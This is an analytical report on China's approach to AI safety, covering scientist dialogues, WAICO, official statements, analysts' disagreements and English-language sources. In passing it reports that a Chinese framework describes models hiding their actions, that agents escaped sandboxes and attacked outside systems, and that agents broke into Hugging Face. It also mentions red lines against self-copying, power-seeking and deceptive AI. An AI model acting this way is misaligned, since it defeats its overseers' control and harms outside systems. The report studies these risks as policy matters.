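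Kyle Chan of Brookings, also quoted by EconoTimes, suggests starting by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. Sheehan thinks the most important safety measures will be domestic for now, and that a promise by one country is unlikely to lead the other to act. On that view, the talks are mainly useful for letting officials warn each other about new risks and compare ways of testing for them.

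### Scientists who speak for themselves

Unofficial dialogues have produced much more specific language on catastrophic risk. The best known is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in England in October 2023. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell convened it with two Tsinghua professors, Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin. Xue Lan and Zeng Yi have also taken part. Later meetings took place in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai.

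Participants at the Beijing meeting in March 2024 proposed five red lines against AI systems that replicate or improve themselves, seek power, help build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyber attacks or deceive their creators. Under the first, no AI system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". A tester can check whether a system copied itself and whether a person approved the copying.

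The Chinese participants have access to officials but no authority to bind them. Yao has unusually high standing, and Xi wrote to him in 2024 to praise his work. Officials may therefore read a warning from him, but he can't order DeepSeek to stop a training run.

Clear traces of these dialogues in government texts are hard to find. China was already calling for AI to stay under human control before the Beijing meeting, so that phrase can't have come from the meeting's statement. The call for red lines reappeared in the document CnAISDA presented in Paris in 2025. But CnAISDA is not formally part of the government, and the resemblance is probably because Yao and Xue are leading figures in both CnAISDA and the dialogues.

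CnAISDA's creation is better evidence that unofficial contacts can matter. According to Sheehan, foreign AI policy contacts told China in 2024 that it would need its own safety institute even to be considered for the new international network. Chinese experts then pressed their government to create one.

Chinese scientists also contribute to the International AI Safety Report, an evidence review led by Bengio. For the first full edition, published in January 2025, Zeng represented China on an advisory panel of government nominees, and Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin were among the senior advisers. A nominee can object to a draft or supply evidence, but the report makes no policy recommendations, so taking part did not commit China to anything. The report does give Chinese and foreign experts a shared account of the research on which to base their arguments.

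The experts also disagree about policy. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December 2026, several Chinese advisers rejected a slowdown, after Anthropic's and OpenAI's chief executives had called for more caution. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* reports that Gao Wen, a member of a national AI advisory committee, put development first. He wanted restrictions only on systems that might exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy, proposed safety standards and compulsory incident reports like those in civil aviation.

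Xue, who moderated, said that AI had already begun to help improve itself, but he too favored close attention to how models behave rather than a general slowdown. Zeng has argued for slowing the race to superintelligence, so a foreigner who had met only one of the two would get a misleading idea of "the Chinese view". The speakers were more united in supporting work with the United States on safety. Gong's incident reports would also fit the new channel well, since a government can't pass on an accident that its companies never reported.

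### From the Global AI Governance Initiative to WAICO

China's multilateral diplomacy reaches many more countries, but it covers safety in less detail. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, two weeks before Britain's Bletchley Park summit. It called for risk-based testing, human control and a larger voice for developing countries, and it opposed "exclusive groups" that hold back other countries' AI. It also supported United Nations discussions on establishing an international institution to govern AI.

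China sent a vice-minister of science, Wu Zhaohui, to the Bletchley summit and a vice premier, Zhang Guoqing, to the Paris summit in 2025. Sheehan suggests the higher rank reflected both the change of subject in Paris and China's stronger engagement. Chinese leaders also believed Britain had invited them at the last minute, whereas France had invited them early and at leader level.

The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 turned the initiative into 13 areas of work. One is safety, where the plan proposes risk assessments, controls matched to the level of risk, a testing system, and shared information about threats and emergencies. These would all be useful, but the plan sets no capability thresholds and doesn't specify who would run the tests. Most of the other areas concern infrastructure, data, open-source technology, industrial uses, energy, and training for developing countries.

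On the day China published the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). It was founded in Shanghai a year later, with 29 members, at the conference where Xi spoke about openness and loss of control. The 2025 proposal gave it three purposes:

- cooperation on innovation, for example by matching countries that need AI with suppliers
- inclusive development, mainly by helping poorer countries train people and build up their own AI industries
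- joint governance, by bringing national rules and technical standards closer together

The first two are industrial policy and development aid. Safety comes under the third, where members could agree on how to test a model or report an accident. The proposal did not give WAICO the power to inspect a laboratory or demand a model before release.

WAICO also fits awkwardly with China's support for the United Nations. In September 2026 a reporter asked Guo whether the dialogue with Washington would be enough to govern AI globally. He answered that China wanted the UN to be the main channel, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). WAICO is a separate organisation based in a Chinese city, though Chinese diplomats can present it as support for the UN's work.

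WAICO may be a way for China to extend its influence. China proposed and hosts it, and members that already build on Chinese open-weight models may find it easiest to buy Chinese cloud services too. They might then support Beijing's objections to American export controls.

Poorer states have good reasons of their own to join, though. In 2024 a UN advisory body counted 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that took part in none of seven prominent international initiatives on AI governance. A ministry in one of these countries may have nobody who can judge whether a foreign chatbot is safe to use in a hospital. Training from China would help, even if China also gained from it. The United States isn't offering alternative global rules; Trump told the Shenzhen summit that it opposed any that could "control or stifle" AI.

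The two readings are compatible, and WAICO's early conduct should show how much weight each deserves. If its training covers only Chinese products and Beijing chooses its senior staff, the case that it serves Chinese influence becomes much stronger. If members can use its money to test any model, including Chinese ones, WAICO would meet a real need and might find faults that Chinese developers would rather not publish.

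## How analysts read the evidence and where they disagree

On 14 September 2026, TC260 released the third edition of its framework, which gives examples of models hiding what they have done and breaking out of test environments. The same day, an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily called American executives' appeals to moderate frontier AI a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, and a Foreign Ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering", according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. An analyst could cite either the framework or these statements as China's view of AI risk. They contradict each other less than they seem to, because the framework is guidance for engineers and companies on what to watch for, while the editorial and the spokesman were answering foreigners.

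### Questions to ask of an official statement

Five questions help an analyst weigh any Chinese statement on AI risk:

- Who made it, and what can that person or body decide?
- What kind of document is it in?
- Who was it for?
- What do the original words say?
- What happened afterwards?

Officials seldom have both high rank and detailed knowledge. A member of the Politburo Standing Committee can change national priorities but may know little about how to test a model, while a deputy head of a CAC bureau lacks that power but may have read a draft of next year's rules.

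Cowhig (2026), in *2026: Safeguarding the Sound Development of Artificial Intelligence Through Rule of Law in Cybersecurity*, introduces a professor's article from *Guangming Daily*, the Party's newspaper for academics and other intellectuals. The Party journal *Qiushi* reprinted it. Editors evidently found the article acceptable and perhaps useful, but it is still one professor's opinion, even though it appeared in important outlets.

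Officials choose what to emphasise depending on the audience. In August 2026 Sun Xiaobo, the Foreign Ministry official responsible for AI affairs, told a United Nations meeting that China was accelerating research into broader AI legislation, according to The Straits Times. In April, state media had told Chinese readers that conditions for a unified AI law were "not ripe". Both statements can be true, since researching legislation is different from drafting a bill, but a diplomat who heard only Sun would probably expect a law too soon.

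The original words are most informative when they depart from what officials usually say. "Safe, reliable and controllable" is a stock phrase, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #20* read its use in a 2025 essay on national security as a hint of concern about loss of control. This inference is weak because officials use "controllable" in several senses. In DigiChina's forum on Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group found a better clue in the speech's structure. Leaders used to mention safety briefly near the end of their remarks, but Xi gave it a prominent place.

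What happens after a speech is the best evidence of commitment, but also the easiest to misread. Chinese agencies take months to write a plan or standard, so one that appears a few weeks after a speech was probably already under way. A named drafter, a deadline, a budget or a test is stronger evidence than another speech repeating the first.

### Four statements compared

| | Ding Xuexiang at Davos | Arms control white paper | Wang Lihong's remarks | Chen Yixin's article |
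|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 January 2025 | 27 November 2025 | 1 September 2026 | 13 September 2026 |
| Author's position | Executive vice premier, one of China's top seven leaders | State Council Information Office | Deputy head of a CAC bureau | Minister of state security |
| Form | Speech | Government policy paper | Press conference | Signed magazine article |
| Main audience | Foreign leaders and executives | Foreign governments | Chinese public | Chinese officials |
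| Key words | A "gray rhino" | AI–chemical risks are "increasingly prominent" | "Extreme loss-of-control risk" (极端失控风险) | "Political security" (政治安全) comes first of six risks |
| What followed | AI entered the national emergency plan in February 2025 | No known test or rule on chemical misuse | Framework 3.0, two weeks later | No known decision on the supervision platform he proposed |

Ding has by far the highest rank of the three officials, but the danger he described was unchecked competition between countries, not AI itself. He called it a "gray rhino", meaning a likely threat that people neglect. Concordia AI reports that he promised China would not join "reckless" competition. He also compared safety to a car's brakes, without which nobody can accelerate with confidence. He asked for the United Nations to have a central role, as it had in nuclear and biological governance. These remarks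 suited an audience worried about an arms race and also supported China's case against American export controls.

Ding's choice of words is still useful as evidence. Top officials rarely call a specific risk a gray rhino, and when they used the term for financial risks, government action tended to accompany it. On 25 February 2025, a revised National Emergency Response Plan listed AI safety among the risks to monitor, alongside animal epidemics and financial anomalies. Three days later, a Politburo study session placed AI risks under public security. Officials must have been revising the emergency plan before Ding spoke in Switzerland, so the speech and the plan probably both stem from the Third Plenum's clause on AI. The government's annual work report to the legislature in March didn't mention AI safety.

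The white paper has more formal authority than a speech because it sets out the government's position on arms control. According to AI Safety in China, it appears to be the first policy document directly from the central government to highlight the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals. The paper also says people must keep control of weapon systems, but its sections on nuclear, biological and cyber issues don't mention AI risks.

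One possible explanation for this uneven coverage is diplomatic. China had recently co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, and the drafters may have wanted to advertise the workshop, which the paper mentions. The passage shows that officials accept the link between AI and chemical weapons, but it is poor evidence of how they rank that danger against others. It also did not visibly lead to testing, since WG9's priorities for 2026 included no test of models' chemical weapons knowledge.

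Wang, the lowest-ranking of the three officials, made the plainest statement about loss of control. *中央网信办：当前人工智能领域主要面临5方面安全风险挑战* (Sun 孙, 2026) carries state television's Chinese account, in which she said that an extreme risk of losing control was emerging and that people needed to be highly vigilant. She cited a series of recent incidents at "several tech giants" in which agents escaped a sandbox and attacked real systems outside it. The English version in Global Times is milder, calling the category "model-control risks" and omitting both "extreme" and the appeal for vigilance.

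Concordia AI made a different part of Wang's remarks sound stronger. The headline of its 10 September brief, "China's AI regulator flags loss-of-control and AIxBio risks", probably refers to them. On biology, Wang said that AI had made it easier to enter sensitive fields such as genetics, and that this could lead to breaches of research ethics. She may also have had weapons in mind, but her words fit reckless experiments better than bioterrorism.

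Wang also accused unnamed countries of producing false test reports on large models to discredit other countries' technology. Britain's AI Security Institute had tested Kimi K3 the month before. The accusation matters to anyone who hopes to exchange test results with China, but Reuters left it out of its report.

The framework appeared two weeks later, at the opening of the Cybersecurity Week that Wang's press conference had announced, and it describes the same kind of incident. She was therefore probably previewing a text that TC260 had almost finished, so an analyst should count her remarks and the framework as one piece of evidence.

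Chen's article is the hardest of the four to summarise, as the differences in its news coverage show. The Business Times' *China spy chief warns of AI risks as Anthropic CEO urges brakes*, a Bloomberg story, stressed political control and foreign threats. Reuters stressed the danger of American cyber models. China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) presented the article to foreign readers as a call for better prevention.

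Chen lists six risks, and Bloomberg's emphasis is closest to his. He begins with "hostile forces" that use cheap AI-generated rumours to wage a war of public opinion against China. The other five are cyber attacks, espionage and leaks, foreign technological monopoly, disruption of social governance, and changes in warfare. He does not list loss of control as a separate risk. He treats opaque algorithms as a problem for social governance, because they can amplify prejudice and make it unclear who is responsible for a decision.

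The article also shows how a minister puts warnings in an acceptable frame. In Cowhig's translation, Chen opens with eight aspects of Xi's thinking on AI, including innovation as the main driving force and security as the baseline. He then asks for more AI chip research and computing infrastructure, better early warning, and regular guidance on preventing risks. For him, falling behind in AI is itself a security problem. A foreign reader who quotes only his warnings would miss that he wants China to develop AI faster.

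### The argument that China takes frontier risk seriously

The argument has four premises: official texts name the risk, such texts become standards, the authorities enforce the standards, and enforcement reaches frontier models. It depends on all four, so one weak premise is enough to undermine it.

Official Chinese texts name loss of control as a risk. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, the 2024 edition of TC260's framework said it could not be ruled out that future AI would acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and seek power. The 2025 edition added that a sudden leap in intelligence might come first. By July 2026, Xi was also speaking of loss of control.

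The usual objection is that naming a risk, particularly in a long list, doesn't commit anyone to act on it. A stronger objection is that many of these texts come from the same few offices. The framework, Wang's remarks and the agent standard all come from the CAC or bodies it guides, so the three warnings may reflect the views of one set of officials. But the CAC writes the rules, so its concerns matter more than a dozen warnings from universities.

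There is good evidence that policy texts become standards on AI safety in general, but the evidence is patchy for frontier risk. TC260's draft standards plan of January 2025 listed 24 current and future standards, including planned ones on loss of control and alignment. In March 2025, MIIT's AI standards committee published a draft guide that covered interpretability and agents and set a target of finishing the standards in two to three years. The mandatory standard on agents is now under way.

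Chinese AI documents tend to cover frontier risk less the closer they get to telling companies what to do. The January plan proposed a guide to building safeguards against loss of control, but Concordia AI couldn't tell whether anyone was writing it. Later that year a standards body issued guidelines for AI emergencies, and Concordia AI found that they mentioned frontier risks only briefly. TC260's report on agents likewise focuses on near-term operational problems, such as leaked data. The national standard for chatbots dropped an earlier document's warnings about self-copying models and biological weapons. Frontier risk may get less coverage in these documents because engineers don't yet know how to set a pass mark for loss of control, or because companies on the drafting committees prefer requirements they can already meet.

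The authorities do enforce some standards. In 2023 companies held back their chatbots for months until the CAC had finished its rules, a serious delay when they were competing with American companies. But the agency has mostly enforced requirements on content, which are politically important to it and fairly easy to check. The AI article in the amended Cybersecurity Law contains no requirement that the agency could enforce against a developer.

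Enforcement applies to the companies that build frontier models, since they must register their public chatbots, but it hardly covers the models' dangerous abilities. The registration test doesn't measure those abilities, and companies don't have to register models they use only internally. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 is the closest thing to a counterexample. Axios reports that the company planned to withhold the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls. Z.ai announced the delay as its own decision, so it is evidence of the company's caution rather than of enforcement, unless a regulator privately asked for it.

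Someone who accepts the argument could reply that this objection sets the bar too high. The American government's process for testing cyber abilities is voluntary, so by the same reasoning the United States doesn't take frontier risk seriously either. That is a fair point about double standards, but the argument still lacks the premise it needs.

Another argument is based on China's interests and doesn't depend on official texts. In July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* predicted that Chinese models would probably become truly dangerous within six months. Beijing would then have much the same reasons as Washington to be cautious, because open models with strong cyber skills threaten Chinese networks too. The October proposal on export controls and the weaker hacking skills of some new models fit this prediction quite well.

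The prediction works best for risks that a government can easily see. Leaders can understand an attack on a power grid without holding unusual beliefs about AI. Loss of control could develop inside a laboratory and cause no visible damage until late, so self-interest might produce strict rules on hacking but none on deception by AI models. When talk of export limits began, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies wrote in DigiChina's forum that it was unclear whether officials feared misaligned models or the loss of Chinese know-how to foreigners.

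### Why careful readers reach different conclusions

AFP's *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* (2026) quotes Kevin Xu, a technology investor, who sees "more similarities than differences" between China and the United States on AI safety. Brian Tse, head of Concordia AI, told Reuters that Chinese and American experts largely agree about the risks but differ in how they frame and prioritise them. Most of the disagreement among analysts is about whether the similarities or the differences in priorities matter more.

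In AI Frontiers, Singer, Elmgren and Guest cautiously support the optimistic view. They consider the testing by CnAISDA's members, especially Shanghai AI Laboratory, a promising sign. The laboratory studied many of the same dangers as Western evaluators and used the British institute's testing software, Inspect. They also report that an NDRC official has publicly confirmed that the government backs CnAISDA.

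Readers of the article often remember only its promising signs. The three authors write that this progress shouldn't be mistaken for a high absolute level of concern, and that China puts frontier safety below development and growth. They found that, as of 2025, none of the Chinese companies that had signed the international commitments made in Seoul had fulfilled them, though they called compliance elsewhere patchy too. They would be more impressed if CnAISDA took on work inside China, such as testing models before release, which it isn't known to have done.

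In a 2025 article for the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, Colville argues that the apparent agreement is partly an illusion. He disagrees with Singer, who saw a "surprising consensus" in the companies' safety pledge of December 2024, and with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who wrote that China cares about the same risks. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the pledge also had input into the national standard for chatbots. Colville concludes that they probably understand "safety" as the standard does, with the Party's political security first.

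He supports this with sample test questions that a body involved in drafting the standard helped write. In these questions, advocating human rights can count as a threat to state power, and public artwork as extremism. He then asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Zhipu's and DeepSeek's models described the government's record favourably and recommended no programmes. Alibaba's Qwen named some programmes but added praise for official ones.

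The test covered only three chatbots and a handful of questions, but the result agrees with the text of the standard, so the finding about censorship is solid. The inference about the pledge is weaker, because a company can censor its chatbot to comply with the law and still worry about an agent that escapes its sandbox. CAICT also referred the signatories to OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies, which would be odd if the pledge concerned only political content. Colville's more lasting point is that a state's power to shape what people can learn from AI may itself be a catastrophic risk, in which case better enforcement of China's present rules could make the world less safe.

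The Center for a New American Security (CNAS) treats Chinese AI as a security threat and mainly asks what it could do to the United States and its allies. Whether Chinese officials sincerely care about safety matters much less to this analysis. An open-weight model that helps criminals hack a hospital is just as harmful even if the regulator who allowed its release was worried about loss of control. CNAS also warns that officials will sometimes misjudge which models are safe to release, and this applies to well-meaning governments too.

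A threat assessment is a weak basis for judging whether cooperation would help. It also draws attention to Chinese models, although the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 belonged to an American company. Both governments have an interest in preventing that kind of accident, even if each regards the other as a threat.

Analysts could accept the same test results and still disagree about whether a Chinese model is safe. Suppose a new model refuses to write malware and also refuses to discuss democracy in Taiwan. Singer, Elmgren and Guest could count the malware refusal as progress. Colville would object that the same training and the same word, *anquan*, also cover the refusal to discuss Taiwan's democracy. A CNAS analyst would want to know how quickly an attacker could remove the malware refusal.

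### The main English-language sources

| Source | Strength | Position | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI | Regular coverage of policy, standards, research papers and expert opinion, with links to the Chinese | Beijing-based social enterprise that also tests models and helps write standards | Reports on a field in which it takes part |
| ChinAI | Translations of reports and commentary that few foreigners would otherwise see | Newsletter by the scholar Jeff Ding | One person's selection, so it can miss things |
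| DigiChina | Translations, and forums in which experts disagree openly | Project at Stanford University | Doesn't edit some guest translations for accuracy |
| CSET | Complete translations of long technical standards | Research centre at Georgetown University | Translations can appear months after a standard |
| Carnegie | Explains who has power and how rules come about, using fieldwork as well as documents | Think tank based in Washington | Readers can't check what unnamed contacts said |
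| Geopolitechs | Quick translations of official statements, with sceptical comment | Newsletter | Often gives broad judgments without much evidence |
| Trivium China | Close attention to ministries and what their policies mean in practice | Consultancy | Written largely for businesses, with less on technical safety |

A CSET translation is the safest place to start for the wording of a requirement. Trivium or Geopolitechs will usually be faster on a new policy, and a DigiChina forum shows how much room the policy leaves for interpretation. Carnegie is the most useful source on why an agency acted, particularly when its analysts say which parts are guesswork.

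The date of a judgment matters as much as its source. In September 2025, Geopolitechs wrote that the CAC hadn't rushed to issue new binding rules after those on generative AI, and was keeping its influence through TC260's yearly framework. That was a fair description at the time, but seven months later the CAC and four other agencies issued binding rules on human-like AI.

Funding is harder to establish than position. A consultancy obviously depends on its clients, but think tanks and newsletters often don't disclose in an article who paid for it. Concordia AI's newsletter lists Concordia's events, papers and media appearances in detail, which helps readers find conflicts of interest, but these lists don't name its donors.

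### How much depends on Concordia AI

Concordia AI supplies far more of the evidence than its size would suggest. Its reports are the main source for counts of Chinese safety papers and research groups. It organised the English translation of the 2023 model AI law, which DigiChina published with a note that it had not edited the text for accuracy. In September 2026, Reuters relied on Concordia AI's Tse for the claims that Chinese and American experts largely agree and that China's mandatory agent standard would be the world's first. Singer, Elmgren and Guest's best evidence of convergence is a framework that Concordia AI wrote with Shanghai AI Laboratory.

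Concordia AI has contributed to DigiChina, Reuters and AI Frontiers, so an analyst who reads all three may wrongly think that three independent sources agree. Concordia AI also belongs to WG9, hosts a safety forum at the World AI Conference and scores the developers whose policies it describes. These ties don't make its reporting false, but it could lose the access that makes that reporting valuable if it criticised a regulator or laboratory too harshly.

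Selection is a more ordinary problem. A newsletter about AI safety picks out the paragraph on frontier risk from a 100-page plan, and after 30 issues a reader may overestimate how much officials talk about the subject. Concordia AI sometimes corrects for this. One issue of its newsletter covered an expert report, co-led by Zeng Yi, that was released in November 2025 at the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises. The report warned of threats to "even human survival" and proposed international procedures for halting dangerous experiments. Concordia AI also noted that the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI. Those summaries are better evidence of the leadership's priorities than the expert report.

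The newsletters are easier to check because most items describe a document's content first and discuss its "implications" separately. The description usually links to the Chinese text, so anyone who reads Chinese can compare the two. The implications are Concordia AI's opinion and deserve the same scrutiny as an opinion from Carnegie or CNAS.

Other analysts also have ties to the field. According to Colville, two scientists who helped with the chatbot standard had also written a paper on international AI safety with Sheehan and Singer of Carnegie. It would be hard to learn much about Chinese standards without ever working with the people who write them. Analysts can compensate by looking for one source outside this network, preferably the original document, before relying on an important claim.

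### Common errors

A common error is to treat a scholar's draft as policy. DigiChina's translation of the 2023 model law carries a warning that the text is unofficial, but readers don't see it when an article is quoted on its own. Zhou Hui, a senior legal scholar who led the group behind the draft, argued in a 2025 essay that the State Council should be able to suspend AI that poses an existential risk. The government has not announced any plan to take this power, and Zhou acknowledged that lawyers in China disagree about whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law.

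The same confusion can arise when an official website publishes an expert's commentary. Reuters described an "expert interpretation" on the CAC's website which said that the 2025 framework's principle on loss of control was meant to protect human survival. Reuters didn't name the expert, so a hurried reader could mistake this for the regulator's own explanation. China Daily attributes a commentary with that message on the same website to Wang Yingchun, a researcher at Shanghai AI Laboratory. The wording is Wang's, though the CAC's decision to publish it is a sign of approval.

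A different error is to translate *anquan* the same way throughout. English writers, including Concordia AI, usually call the companies' December 2024 pledge the "AI Safety Commitments", but the pledge's own English version says "AI safety and security". Using "safety" alone makes the text look closer to the international commitments from Seoul than it may be, while using "security" alone would make its promise of research on frontier models sound like a cybersecurity plan.

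Wang's remarks show why the translation of *anquan* has to change even within a paragraph. She used the word for the old approach to defending networks, where it means security, and then for the evaluations in which models escaped their sandboxes. Global Times sensibly wrote "cybersecurity" for the first and "safety tests" for the second. Translating the second as "security assessment" would have made those evaluations sound like the compulsory assessment that companies submit when they register a chatbot.

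Analysts also mistakenly assume that Chinese officials are indifferent to a subject when a document leaves it out. The arms control white paper doesn't mention AI and biological weapons, but other Chinese government bodies have discussed that danger. Chen's article didn't mention the appeals from Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down, but he had probably finished writing it before Anthropic's appeal, which The Business Times dates to the day before the article came out. Loss of control isn't among his six headings, but that may be because his ministry's job is to catch spies and protect the state.

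Sometimes Chinese scientists or institutions seem silent on a risk only because English-language sources haven't covered what they said. Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* picked three prominent scientists who had spoken often about AI risk but received less Western coverage than others. Two of them, Huang Tiejun and Zhou Bowen, ran the state-backed laboratories in Beijing and Shanghai. Even a specialist can miss relevant work, as Jeff Ding did when he overlooked CAICT's tests of coding models. Before concluding that a Chinese institution has no interest in a risk, an analyst should search its other publications in Chinese and check whether the risk is part of its job.
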